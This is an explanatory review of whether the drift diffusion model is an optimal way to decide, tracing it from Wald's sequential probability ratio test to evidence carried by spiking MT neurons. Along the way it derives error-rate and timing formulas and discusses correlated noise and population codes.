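# Is the drift diffusion model an optimal way to decide? The normative case under neural constraints

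## The drift diffusion model, noisy neurons and optimal policies

The drift diffusion model (DDM) describes mathematically how a person or an animal chooses between two options using noisy information. Evidence for one option and against the other builds up, with random jitter, until the running total reaches one of two limits. The limit it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there is the decision time. Psychologists fit the model to choices in perception, memory and preference, and neuroscientists use it to interpret the activity of neurons in the monkey brain.

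The drift diffusion model (DDM) comes from statistics. According to its entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abraham Wald published an efficient way of deciding between two hypotheses from noisy data in 1945, and cognitive scientists later applied it to human choices and response times. The model implied that errors take as long as correct answers, which is rarely true. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff fixed this by letting the average speed of accumulation vary from trial to trial. The DDM's statistical origin is also why people call it optimal. Under reasonable assumptions, according to the same entry, it gives the shortest average response time for a desired accuracy. Those assumptions matter because the brain has to decide from the irregular firing of its own neurons rather than from clean data.

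### The random-dot task

Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory task. An observer, often a rhesus monkey, looks at a point in the middle of a screen, and a target appears on each side. After an unpredictable wait, a cloud of dots appears. Some move together to the left or right, while the rest jump to random places. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, describe the version most relevant here, in which the observer watches for as long as it needs and answers by moving its eyes to one of the targets. Each trial therefore provides both a choice and a response time.

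Motion strength is the share of dots that move together, or more exactly the probability that a dot reappears 40 milliseconds later a step along in the direction of motion rather than at a random spot. The monkeys in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex* saw strengths of 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2%. At 0% there is no right answer, so the experimenter rewards a random half of the trials. As the motion gets stronger, accuracy rises from chance to near perfection and responses get faster.

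The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* explains why the stimulus has such an odd design. A single dot rarely makes more than one step in the common direction, so observers have no single feature to track and do best by pooling information across all the dots and over time. The two directions also stay the same at every level of difficulty, so the same neurons carry the relevant signal throughout.

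### The equation and its two formulas

Let x(t) be the accumulated evidence at time t, positive when it favours "right" and negative when it favours "left". It starts at zero and changes according to

dx = μdt + σdW

In a short interval dt, x moves by a steady amount μdt plus a random amount σdW, which comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²dt. The constant μ is the drift rate. It is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward, and larger in size when the motion is stronger. The constant σ sets the amount of noise. The decision ends when x reaches the boundary at +B (choose right) or the one at −B (choose left). The response time is the time x takes to reach a boundary plus a non-decision time for perceiving the dots and moving the eyes, which is about 0.3 seconds in the random-dot task. *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) gives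 328 milliseconds for one data set, and *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) estimated 317 and 291 milliseconds for its two monkeys.

Without boundaries, the accumulated evidence x would have mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. The signal grows in proportion to time and the noise only to its square root, so waiting four times as long doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. Accumulating evidence therefore improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns.

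With boundaries in place, two formulas describe average performance. For rightward motion, so that μ is positive and +B is the correct boundary,

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2μB/σ²))

mean decision time = (B/μ) tanh(μB/σ²)

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gives both formulas in different notation, and both follow from facts about averages. The average of exp(−2μx/σ²) stays at its starting value of 1, because the drift lowers it as fast as the noise raises it. At the end of the decision, x equals −B with probability p, the error rate, and +B otherwise. So (1 − p)exp(−2μB/σ²) + p exp(2μB/σ²) = 1, and solving for p gives the first formula. The second follows because the average of x at the end is B(1 − 2p), which must equal μ times the mean decision time.

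With μ = σ = B = 1 and time in seconds, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12%, and the mean decision time is tanh(1), or about 0.76 seconds. Adding non-decision time brings the average response time to a little over a second. Bogacz and colleagues simulated 100,000 decisions with these values. On average the paths drift toward the correct boundary, but individual paths stall and reverse, and some reach the wrong one. The table shows what happens when the boundary or the drift rate changes while σ stays at 1.

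| Drift rate μ | Boundary B | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 s |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 1.93 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 s |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |

Raising the boundary makes decisions more accurate but slower. Halving the boundary and halving the drift rate reduce accuracy equally, but decisions take four times as long on average with the halved drift rate, so experimenters need response times as well as choices to tell the two apart. Because evidence has no natural unit, multiplying μ, σ and B by the same number doesn't change the model's predictions, and researchers usually fix σ and estimate the other two.

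### Spikes, MT and LIP

Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and the firing rate is the number of spikes per second. When an experimenter shows the same stimulus twice, a neuron in the cortex fires at different moments each time. Steinemann and colleagues describe its spikes as approximately a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike at any instant depends on the current rate and hardly at all on when the last spike came. At a rate of 20 spikes per second, the neuron fires twice on average in a tenth of a second, but about one time in seven it does not fire at all. Experimenters reduce this variability by averaging over many trials. An animal making a decision has only the current trial, though it can pool many neurons.

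The middle temporal area, MT, is one of two areas of the monkey cortex that matter for the random-dot task. It contains neurons that respond to visual motion, nearly all of them more strongly to one direction than to others. Rightward dots raise the firing of neurons tuned to the right and lower the firing of those tuned to the left, and the gap widens with motion strength. The difference between the two groups over a short interval is a natural candidate for the momentary evidence, since its mean corresponds to the drift and its scatter to the noise. The textbook chapter describes causal support from William Newsome's group, which passed weak currents into clusters of MT neurons that shared a preferred direction. The monkeys then chose that direction more often, especially when the dots gave weak evidence.

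The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) links vision to movement, and its neurons fire before an eye movement to a particular place. When one of the targets is in that place, the average firing rate ramps up on trials that end in a choice of that target, and it ramps faster when the motion is stronger. Gold and Shadlen report that the ramps start to differ about 220 milliseconds after the dots appear and converge on a common level about 70 milliseconds before the eyes move, on both short and long trials. The two delays add up to nearly the non-decision time estimated from behaviour alone. Researchers therefore usually identify LIP activity with x(t) and the common level with a boundary.

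Stimulation experiments fit this division of labour. Current in MT changes choices and response times strongly, as a change in drift rate would. Current in LIP has a small effect on choices and a modest one on response times, as if it had shifted x once by a fixed amount. However, when the monkey chooses the other target, the falling LIP rates do not converge on a common lower level, which does not fit a single x between two boundaries. Gold and Shadlen read this as a sign of two accumulators, one for each option, racing towards upper limits. The race and the DDM would be the same model if evidence for one option were always exactly evidence against the other, but in the brain the evidence for the two options is only partly opposed.

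### What makes a policy optimal

A policy is a rule that specifies, for every state of the evidence and every moment, whether to keep sampling or to stop and choose a particular option. It is optimal only relative to an objective, a description of the available evidence and a constraint.

The best policy depends on the objective, which is what the decision maker tries to maximise. Drugowitsch (2015), in *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Perceptual Decision-Making*, shows that if only accuracy counts, the best policy never stops gathering evidence, since more evidence is on average always useful. Stopping makes sense only if taking longer carries a penalty, either a direct one for each second or the loss of reward that the decision maker could be earning elsewhere. Gold and Shadlen warn that behaviour which looks poor against the experimenter's objective may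 be the best possible for the animal's own.

The description of the evidence covers how the samples arise and what the decision maker knows about them beforehand, such as whether the motion strength is the same on every trial. Changing this description can overturn a result. In *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) found that diffusion models give the optimal strategy for choices between rewards only under specific assumptions about the task.

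The constraint is what the decision maker cannot do, however clever its policy. Papers in this field call several different things neural constraints, and they do different work in the argument:

- *Noisy spikes.* The decision maker sees the stimulus only through irregular firing. This sets σ, and the policy has to make the best of it.
- *Limited information capacity.* The brain can transmit only so much about the options, and may be able to choose what to transmit. Woodford (2014), in *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice*, derives the best choice process under such a limit, and reports that it fits choices and response times better than the DDM.
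- *Simple circuits.* Neurons can add inputs, subtract them by inhibition and compare a total with a threshold. A policy that needs more elaborate arithmetic may be out of reach.

Restricting the brain to simple circuits reduces performance surprisingly little in the basic case. Combining independent pieces of evidence means multiplying probabilities, but a circuit that works with their logarithms only has to add. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003), in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, modelled the motion decision with simulated spiking neurons that mimic MT and LIP. Bogacz and colleagues analysed a family of such circuits. In one of them, two units collect evidence for the two options, each unit's activity leaks away, and each unit suppresses the other. The leak pulls the difference between their activities towards zero, and the mutual suppression pushes it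 away from zero. When these forces are equally strong they cancel, and the difference obeys the DDM equation. With any other balance the circuit performs worse. A race between two units that do not inhibit each other cannot be reduced to the DDM, and is not optimal in the same sense.

### Three claims under one name

Calling the DDM optimal can mean that it combines evidence correctly, that its stopping rule has the right shape, or that its boundary is at the right height. A decision maker can get one of these right and another wrong.

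A decision maker combines evidence correctly if they lose no information relevant to the choice. Suppose the drift rate is +μ or −μ with equal probability, and the decision maker knows μ. Then, given accumulated evidence x, the belief that "right" is correct is 1/(1 + exp(−2μx/σ²)). This doesn't depend on how long the evidence took to arrive or in what order, so a running sum is enough, and Drugowitsch points out that the decision maker never needs to compute the belief. An accumulator that lets early evidence fade loses relevant information. With μ = σ = 1, an x of 1 corresponds to a belief of 88%, which is also the accuracy of a decision maker who stops there.

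Sampling for another instant is worthwhile when the expected improvement in the choice exceeds the penalty for the extra time. In the case just described, the expected improvement depends only on the current belief, which depends only on x. If the penalty per unit of time is also constant, the best boundaries are flat, so B should stay constant. This argument fails when motion strength varies unpredictably between trials, because elapsed time then carries information about how hard the trial is, and the best boundary generally falls over time.

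Flat boundaries give the fastest decisions for a given accuracy, but they can be set at any height, and the best height depends on which accuracy to aim for. Suppose a correct choice earns 1, an error earns nothing, and each second of deliberation subtracts c. For μ = σ = 1, substituting the two formulas into this objective and maximising gives sinh(2B) + 2B = 1/c. The boundary in the worked example, B = 1, is therefore best only if c is about 0.18. If c is 0.1, the best boundary is about 1.34, which lowers the error rate to 6% and raises the mean decision time to 1.17 seconds.

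### Why a good fit does not show optimality

The DDM fits random-dot data well with few parameters. Palmer and colleagues assumed that the drift rate is proportional to motion strength, which leaves three parameters (sensitivity to motion, the boundary and the non-decision time). Together these determine both accuracy and mean response time at every motion strength, so the two curves cannot vary independently. For example, at the motion strength that gives 75% correct, the mean response time must lie 91% of the way from its lowest value to its highest. The model accounted for both curves in their experiments, including when they instructed observers to favour speed or accuracy.

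That is good evidence that speed and accuracy are coupled in the way the DDM predicts. It is not evidence that the boundary is at the best height, because the height is a fitted parameter, and the model fits equally well when an observer's boundary is far too low or far too high. Working backwards from the fitted boundary to a cost of time that would justify it doesn't help, because every positive B satisfies the condition above for some c, so any observer would count as optimal. The claim of optimality can be tested only if the experimenter fixes the objective in advance or measures it in some other way.

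A good fit is also weak evidence for the other two claims. The extended DDM includes drift variability because it improves the fit, but flat boundaries are no longer optimal when drift rates are unpredictable, so the model that describes behaviour better has a weaker claim to optimality. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* lists common observations that accumulation models predict, such as accuracy improving when the stimulus lasts longer. But an observer who adds up no evidence and waits for one sample extreme enough to act on would also become more accurate, because a longer stimulus gives more chances for such a sample to occur.

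## Wald's test of two hypotheses with evidence of known strength

The case for the DDM being optimal is strongest when the decision maker knows everything about the evidence except which answer it favours. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and the decision maker has to say which. Each toss costs a small amount c, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns nothing, and the number of tosses is unlimited. The random-dot task has the same form when every trial uses the same motion strength, because the observer then knows the strength and has to work out only the direction.

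George Barnard developed the theory of such problems in the 1940s, independently of Wald. Wald traced the idea of a sequential test, which has no sample size fixed in advance, to work by Dodge and Romig in 1929 (Campbell and Zhang, 2025, *A Bayesian Sequential Soft Classification Problem for a Brownian Motion's Drift*).

### Why the best rule has two fixed limits

A head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and a tail is half as probable. The tosses are independent, so these ratios multiply. After any number of tosses the likelihood ratio is 2^d, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. If both biases were equally probable at the start, the belief g that the coin favours heads is 2^d/(1 + 2^d). A lead of two heads gives a belief of 80%, whether after 4 tosses or 40.

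At each point the decision maker can answer "heads", which pays g on average, answer "tails", which pays 1 − g, or toss again. Let V(g) be the expected payoff from here on under the best policy, and g′ the belief after one more toss. Then

V(g) = max{g, 1 − g, average of V(g′) − c}

This is Bellman's equation, which Drugowitsch uses to derive the optimal policy. The number of tosses so far does not appear in it. Compare a decision maker who has a lead of two after 4 tosses with one who has the same lead after 40. They hold the same belief about the same coin, and the next toss would reduce their payoffs by the same amount. What the second has already lost on the 36 extra tosses does not depend on what happens next. Each can therefore copy the other's plan and expect the same payoff from then on, so if continuing is worthwhile for one, it is worthwhile for both. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes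 on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proves the general version by constructing the copied plan explicitly.

The stopping rule therefore depends only on belief, but there could still be several separate ranges of belief in which to stop. To rule this out, take any plan that involves at least one more toss. Its expected payoff is g times its average payoff if the coin favours heads, plus 1 − g times its average payoff if the coin favours tails, which is a straight line when plotted against g. The highest expected payoff from any such plan at each g is the upper edge of all these lines, a curve that bends upwards. Answering "heads" at once has an expected payoff of g, which is also a straight line. A curve that bends upwards can lie below a straight line along only one unbroken stretch, and here that stretch includes g = 1, where another toss would only waste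 c. So there is a single belief above which the decision maker should stop and answer "heads", and by the same reasoning a single belief below which they should stop and answer "tails". If c is too large, the two limits meet, and the best policy is to guess without tossing.

This rule is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The decision maker keeps sampling while the likelihood ratio stays between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and chooses as soon as the ratio reaches either limit. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood ratio moves up or down with each sample like a random walk. For the coin, each toss moves it by log 2.

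Suppose the rule is to stop when either side leads by five. The error rate is then 1/33, about 3%, and the average number of tosses is 14.1. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, covers the same coin-like problem with the number of tosses fixed in advance. It then takes 23 tosses to bring the error rate below 5%, to 4.8%.

### From the test to the DDM

For evidence that arrives continuously, divide time into short intervals of length δt. The momentary evidence y in each interval comes from a normal distribution with variance σ²δt and mean +μδt if the motion is rightward or −μδt if it is leftward. The log-likelihood ratio for one interval is

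[(y + μδt)² − (y − μδt)²]/(2σ²δt) = 2μy/σ²

Summing over the intervals gives a log-likelihood ratio of 2μx/σ², which is proportional to the accumulated evidence x. A test that stops when this ratio reaches +L or −L therefore stops when x reaches +B or −B, with B = σ²L/(2μ). As δt shrinks to zero, the random walk becomes the diffusion dx = μdt + σdW, and the test becomes a DDM with flat boundaries. Bogacz and colleagues add that the normal distribution is a reasonable assumption if each piece of momentary evidence pools many smaller observations, such as those from different parts of the visual field or from many neurons.

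The limits follow from the error rates. Every evidence path that ends in the answer "right" is at least b times as probable under rightward motion as under leftward motion, so the total probability of answering "right" is also at least b times as high when the motion is rightward. If both kinds of error have probability ε, then (1 − ε)/ε is at least b. With discrete samples the likelihood ratio can jump past its limit, so (1 − ε)/ε may be slightly larger than b. A continuous path cannot jump, so the two are equal. In the worked example with μ = σ = B = 1, the log-likelihood ratio at the boundary is 2, so the evidence is about 7.4 times as probable under one direction as under the other.

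The cost of time fixes the height of the boundary. Campbell and Zhang give the equation for how belief changes in continuous time. With drift rates of +μ and −μ it becomes dg = (2μ/σ)g(1 − g)dW. Belief moves most when it is near one half and hardly at all when the decision maker is nearly sure, so further evidence is worth less and less. While sampling is the best action, the gain from one more instant must equal its cost:

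2(μ²/σ²)g²(1 − g)²V″(g) = c

At the upper boundary, V must have the same height and slope as the line g. For μ = σ = 1, solving the equation under these conditions gives sinh(2B) + 2B = 1/c. Choosing the best height among flat boundaries gave the same condition earlier, but this derivation does not require the boundaries to be flat. Drugowitsch also computed the boundary both ways for a range of costs and difficulties, and the results matched closely.

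The belief at which it is best to stop depends on the strength of the evidence. At c = 0.1 and μ = σ = 1, the best boundary found earlier corresponds to a belief of about 94%. If the drift rate is half as large, the decision maker should stop at about 75%, because each second of sampling provides less information.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

The argument so far has relied on a particular cost of sampling and a particular reward, but Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved a more general result in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Whichever of two hypotheses is true, an SPRT with limits a < 1 < b needs no more samples on average than any other test of the same hypotheses whose probability of error is no higher than the SPRT's under each hypothesis. This holds whether the other test uses a fixed or variable number of samples.

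The theorem rules out saving samples under one hypothesis by using more under the other, a result the MIT notes call "unexpectedly strong". Skibinsky sets out a proof due to Le Cam. For any pair of limits and any prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, there are costs of sampling and of error that make the SPRT with those limits the best policy. Another test with error rates no higher than the SPRT's therefore cannot use fewer samples on average, weighted by the prior probabilities. Since this holds for every prior, including priors that put nearly all the weight on one hypothesis, it holds for each hypothesis separately.

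Bogacz and colleagues apply the theorem to any objective that depends only on the error rate and the mean decision time, and that never improves when decisions take longer. The SPRT with the same error rate as the best rival policy is at least as fast, so it does at least as well. Constant decision boundaries are therefore optimal for all such objectives, including reward rate and those that penalize every second of decision time.

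### How much time the test saves

The sequential test can be compared with a decision maker who always watches for a fixed time T and then picks the more probable direction, given here by the sign of x. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had shown in 1933 that comparing likelihoods is the best way to use a sample of fixed size. At time T the signal-to-noise ratio is (μ/σ)√T, so the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −(μ/σ)√T. Matching the 12% error rate of the worked example requires (μ/σ)√T to be about 1.18, so T is 1.39 seconds, while the sequential test takes 0.76 seconds on average. The table shows the same comparison for other error rates, with μ = σ = 1.

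| Error rate | Fixed time | Mean time of the SPRT | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.38 s | 0.23 s | 39% |
| 12% | 1.39 s | 0.76 s | 45% |
| 5% | 2.71 s | 1.32 s | 51% |
| 1% | 5.41 s | 2.25 s | 58% |

The sequential test saves time on trials where the evidence is clear early. A fixed-time observer keeps watching long after the answer is obvious on those trials, and on others has to answer while the evidence is still nearly balanced. The theorem is only about average decision time. In the 12% case, about one sequential decision in eight takes longer than 1.39 seconds, so someone facing a strict deadline would need a different policy.

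### What the theorem assumes

The mathematical result rests on these conditions:

- There are only two hypotheses, and the decision maker knows the exact probability of every possible sample under each. In the random-dot task this means knowing the motion strength.
- Samples are independent of each other, given the true hypothesis.
- Every sample in a trial comes from the same distribution, so the evidence does not become stronger or weaker as the trial goes on.
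- The samples are simply there to be taken. The decision maker cannot choose what to look at or how precisely to represent it.
- There is no deadline or other limit on the number of samples.
- Only the two error rates and the average number of samples matter.

Wald and Wolfowitz also assumed that the rival's average number of samples exists, a technical condition that Skibinsky's version of the proof does without.

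Applying the result to a person or a monkey requires further assumptions. Each second must carry the same penalty. If the penalty per second rises during the trial, the best boundaries change with time, even when the evidence has a known strength. All correct answers must be equally valuable and all errors equally bad, which is reasonable for dots but less so for a choice between two foods. Finally, the brain must add up the evidence without losing any of it or adding noise, and the adding must carry no penalty.

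If rightward motion is more common than leftward, the belief that motion is rightward starts above one half, but the limits on belief stay the same. Both boundaries on accumulated evidence therefore shift down by the same amount.

### The test as a theory of reaction times

Stone (1960), in *Models for Choice-Reaction Time*, applied Wald's test to people who have to identify one of two signals as quickly as they can. Stone divided the reaction time into input, decision and motor times, and applied the test only to the decision time. In the model, a "computer" in the person's head receives a stream of noisy information, turns each sample into a number, adds it to a running total and responds when the total passes one of two constants. The best number to add is the log-likelihood ratio, which requires the person to know the distribution of the samples under each signal. Stone suggested that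 people could learn these distributions over many trials with feedback, but doubted that Wald's kind of optimality would appeal to everyone and thought some people might need suitable rewards to adopt it. The paper has no data because Stone thought too little was available and wanted to avoid rejecting models prematurely.

*Optimal Strategies for Seeking Information* (Edwards, 1965) treated statistical tests and choice reaction times as examples of the same problem of how much information to gather. Edwards also supervised a dissertation by Swensson that built the cost of time into the experiment. Swensson's *The Elusive Tradeoff* studied speed and accuracy in tasks with a continuous charge for time, which is the condition the constant c describes.

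Donald Laming's 1968 book gave the theory its fullest early treatment. As Bogacz and colleagues describe it, a person makes a series of brief observations of the stimulus, and each adds information equal to its log-likelihood ratio. Laming (2010) later concluded in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* that simple normative models of how prior probabilities affect performance "do not agree with the data". People's responses depend on what happened on recent trials, and the balance they settle into is generally not optimal.

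Stone had seen that, whatever the details of the evidence, the test predicts that wrong and correct answers have the same distribution of decision times for a given response, not just the same mean. In the symmetrical DDM, a decision ends when x reaches +B or −B. In the worked example, the belief at that point is 88%, whether the decision took a fifth of a second or three seconds. So 12% of both fast and slow decisions are wrong, and errors have the same distribution of times as correct answers. Testing this on measured reaction times only requires assuming that input and motor times don't depend on whether the answer is right.

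Contrary to the prediction, errors are sometimes faster than correct responses and sometimes slower. Laming explained fast errors by proposing that people start sampling before the stimulus appears. The noise they collect moves x towards one boundary, and when this is the wrong boundary, the decision is often both quick and mistaken. Laming thus dropped Stone's assumption that people know when the signal begins. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, obtained fast errors by letting the starting point vary from trial to trial.

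Slow errors are the more serious problem for the claim of optimality. With slow errors, late decisions are less accurate than early ones, so people do not stop at the constant belief that Wald's test requires. Drift variability reproduces slow errors because most errors then come from trials with weak evidence, which also take longer.

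## Motion evidence carried by spiking neurons

Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios, but area MT provides only irregular spikes. For the DDM to be optimal when neurons supply the evidence, some simple operation on those spikes has to produce the log-likelihood ratios.

### What the MT recordings showed

William Newsome, Kenneth Britten, Michael Shadlen and their colleagues recorded from single MT neurons while monkeys judged which way random dots were moving. They calculated how accurately an observer could tell the two directions apart from one neuron's spikes, and found that this accuracy rivalled the monkey's. They also found that when a neuron happened to fire more than usual for a given stimulus, the monkey was slightly but reliably more likely to choose the direction that the neuron preferred.

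An animal that averaged hundreds of independent neurons would be far more accurate than any one of them, and one neuron's random variation would hardly affect the animal's choices. So the monkeys relied either on very few neurons or on many whose activity is somewhat correlated. The second explanation is more likely, and it affects how much evidence a large pool of neurons can supply.

### Counting spikes is enough for two Poisson pools

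One neuron's response is hard to interpret alone, because 35 spikes per second may be high for one neuron and low for another. Gold and Shadlen (2002), in *Banburismus and the Brain*, propose that the brain avoids this problem by subtracting the firing rate of an "antineuron", which prefers the opposite direction of motion, from the neuron's own rate. In their proposal, this difference is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, so the brain doesn't need to store the full distribution of each neuron's responses to every stimulus.

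They model this on how Alan Turing's team at Bletchley Park tested whether two German messages came from Enigma machines with the same settings. The codebreakers compared the messages letter by letter. Letters matched about one time in 13 if the settings were the same and one time in 26 if they were different, so each match doubled the odds that the settings were the same and each mismatch reduced them by 4%. The team added up the logarithms of these factors and stopped when the total reached a fixed limit, as in Wald's test.

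With spikes, the calculation is just as short. Suppose pool 1 prefers rightward motion and pool 2 prefers leftward motion. When the dots move right, pool 1 fires at the higher rate λ1 and pool 2 at the lower rate λ2. When they move left, the rates swap. The spikes come from independent Poisson processes, so the probability of n spikes in time t at rate λ is (λt)ⁿexp(−λt)/n!. If the pools have fired n1 and n2 spikes, the probability of those counts is

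- (λ1t)^n1 (λ2t)^n2 exp(−(λ1 + λ2)t)/(n1! n2!) for rightward motion
- (λ2t)^n1 (λ1t)^n2 exp(−(λ1 + λ2)t)/(n1! n2!) for leftward motion

The exponentials, the factorials and the powers of t are the same in both lines, so they cancel when one is divided by the other. The likelihood ratio is (λ1/λ2)^(n1 − n2), and its logarithm is

(n1 − n2) ln(λ1/λ2)

This is the coin problem again, with a spike from pool 1 as a head and a spike from pool 2 as a tail. The spikes' timing carries no information about direction, because the two pools together fire at the rate λ1 + λ2 whichever way the dots move.

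For rates of 40 and 30 spikes per second, each extra spike from pool 1 adds ln(40/30), or 0.288, to the log odds on "right", which multiplies the odds by 4/3. Odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, require a lead of 3/0.288, or about 10.4 spikes. A lead of 10 gives odds of about 18 to 1.

The subtraction works because the two pools swap rates when the motion reverses. An observer with only pool 1 would have a log-likelihood ratio of n1 ln(λ1/λ2) − (λ1 − λ2)t. Every spike would add 0.288 and every second would subtract 10, so the observer would need to know the elapsed time and the exact rates to tell whether a count was high or low. If the pools differed in size or resting rate, their spikes would have different weights, and the observer would generally need to track time again.

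Zhang and Bogacz (2010), in *Optimal Decision Making on the Basis of Evidence Represented in Spike Trains*, derived this rule and worked out how it performs. If the observer stops at a lead of z spikes and each pool has M independent neurons, then

accuracy = 1/(1 + (λ2/λ1)^z)

mean decision time = z/(M(λ1 − λ2)) × tanh((z/2) ln(λ1/λ2))

With one neuron per pool, firing rates of 40 and 30 spikes per second, and a required lead of 10 spikes, accuracy is 94.7% and the mean decision time is 0.89 seconds. Zhang and Bogacz also simulated a race, in which each pool's spikes go to a separate counter and the first counter to reach a limit determines the choice. At the same accuracy, the race took longer. A race treats a count of 20 to 19 the same as a count of 20 to 5, although 20 to 19 provides almost no evidence for either choice.

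### The diffusion limit

The lead n1 − n2 moves in steps of one spike, up at rate Mλ1 and down at rate Mλ2. Over a time t its mean is M(λ1 − λ2)t. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and the variances of independent counts add, so the variance of the lead is M(λ1 + λ2)t. When the boundary is many spikes away, the individual steps hardly matter and the lead behaves like the accumulated evidence x in a DDM with

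μ = M(λ1 − λ2) and σ² = M(λ1 + λ2)

The earlier step from Wald's test to the DDM assumed normally distributed samples. In *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, Moehlis, Brown and colleagues show that the same limit holds for independent increments from any distribution with finite variance.

In the DDM, each unit of x adds 2μ/σ² to the log-likelihood ratio. For rates of 40 and 30, this is 20/70, or 0.286. The exact value is 0.288. The table gives the same comparison for three pairs of rates that Zhang and Bogacz estimated from Britten's MT recordings, with one neuron per pool.

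| Rate for preferred direction | Rate for opposite direction | Drift rate μ | Variance σ² | Exact weight of a spike | Weight in the DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.75 | 41.25 | 9.5 | 92 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 56.49 | 37.50 | 19 | 94 | 0.410 | 0.404 |
| 68 | 30 | 38 | 98 | 0.818 | 0.776 |

The approximation is excellent when the rates are close and about 5% off when one is more than twice the other. The table also supports the usual practice of fixing σ and letting only the drift rate vary with motion strength, because the drift rate quadruples from the first row to the last while the standard deviation of the noise rises by about 3%.

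Many simulations replace each pool's spikes with normally distributed samples whose variance is proportional to their mean, as it is for real neurons, but this approximation goes badly wrong. Zhang and Bogacz show that the best rule for such samples is to add up the difference between their squares, not the difference between the samples themselves. When they simulated both rules for rates of 55 and 37 at 90% accuracy, the decision time of the squaring rule fell towards zero as they shortened the time step. This happens because the spread of the samples differs between the two pools, and an observer can measure the spread from many tiny samples in an arbitrarily short time. This is impossible with real spikes, because a neuron fires at most once in a very short interval. Bogacz's group had used the flawed input in an earlier study, and got a qualitatively different pattern of results when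 they repeated it with spikes.

### Noise that neurons share

In the formulas above, accuracy doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but decision time does. With 100 independent neurons in each pool, reaching a lead of 10 spikes would take 9 milliseconds on average. Monkeys take hundreds of milliseconds, excluding non-decision time. Requiring a much larger lead would lengthen the predicted time, but then the monkeys would make hardly any errors. Noise shared between neurons explains part of the gap between the predicted and observed times.

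Noise shared by the two pools does not weaken the evidence from the difference in their responses. Gold and Shadlen derived the log-likelihood ratio for a neuron and an antineuron whose responses x and y are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ. It is still proportional to x − y, and the correlation only multiplies it by 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.2, a given difference is 25% stronger evidence, because fluctuations common to both neurons cancel in the subtraction.

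Noise that neurons share only within their own pool does not cancel. Suppose each pair of neurons in a pool has a correlation of 0.1, and neurons in different pools are independent. The variance of the average of M neurons is (0.9/M + 0.1) times the variance of a single neuron. Averaging a hundred such neurons therefore reduces noise about as much as averaging nine independent ones, and averaging more can never match more than ten. If the shared fluctuations are independent from one moment to the next, the DDM still describes the lead, but the best possible decision at 95% accuracy takes about 100 milliseconds instead of 9.

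Zhang and Bogacz could not find formulas for correlated spike trains, but they expect accuracy at a given lead to depend on pool size if neurons are correlated. They also note that spike counts in the cortex have a variance of 1 to 1.5 times the mean, whereas Poisson counts have a variance equal to the mean. At 1.5 times, each spike should get two thirds of its Poisson weight, so odds of e³ require a lead of about 16 spikes instead of 10. An observer who still stopped at a lead of 10 would be less accurate than they thought.

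Fluctuations that last for a whole trial are a more serious problem because waiting does not average them out. If one pool happens to be more excitable for a second or two, the lead drifts at the wrong speed for the entire decision. Wald's theorem does not cover this drift variability.

### From two pools to a whole population

MT neurons prefer directions all around the circle, not only left and right. If they are independent Poisson neurons whose total firing rate is the same for leftward and rightward motion, the log-likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of their spike counts. Each neuron's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its firing rate for rightward motion to its rate for leftward motion. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, proposed that the brain computes likelihoods with such weighted sums. The weights could be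 the strengths of the connections from MT neurons to the accumulator.

Zhang and Bogacz describe a neuron that fires at 68 spikes per second for its preferred direction and 30 for the opposite one, and its firing rate falls along a bell-shaped curve between the two. With these figures, a spike from a neuron that prefers rightward motion has a weight of 0.82. The weight is 0.57 for a neuron tuned 45 degrees away and zero for one that prefers upward motion.

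All these weights depend on motion strength. In the table above, a lead of nine spikes gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the first pair of rates and about 1,600 to 1 for the last. If every trial has the same motion strength, the observer can ignore the weight and learn which lead works best. If strengths are mixed, the sign of the difference in firing still shows which direction is more probable, but its size no longer gives the odds. Gold and Shadlen argued that the evidence remains proportional to this difference, because mixing strengths only makes the responses of neuron and antineuron correlated. But their formula assumes that the noise correlation is the same on every sample, and motion strength stays the same throughout a trial.

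Jeffrey Beck and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2008, using probabilistic population codes. In such a code, the activity of a whole population of neurons represents a probability distribution over the possible stimuli, not just a best guess. Their key assumption is that the probability of a pattern of spikes r, given direction s and motion strength c, has the form

P(r | s, c) = φ(r, c) exp(h(s)·r)

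Here h(s)·r is a weighted sum of the spike counts. The weights h depend on the direction but not on the motion strength, which appears only in φ. When an observer compares two directions, φ cancels, so adding up spikes with fixed weights gives the correct belief on every trial.

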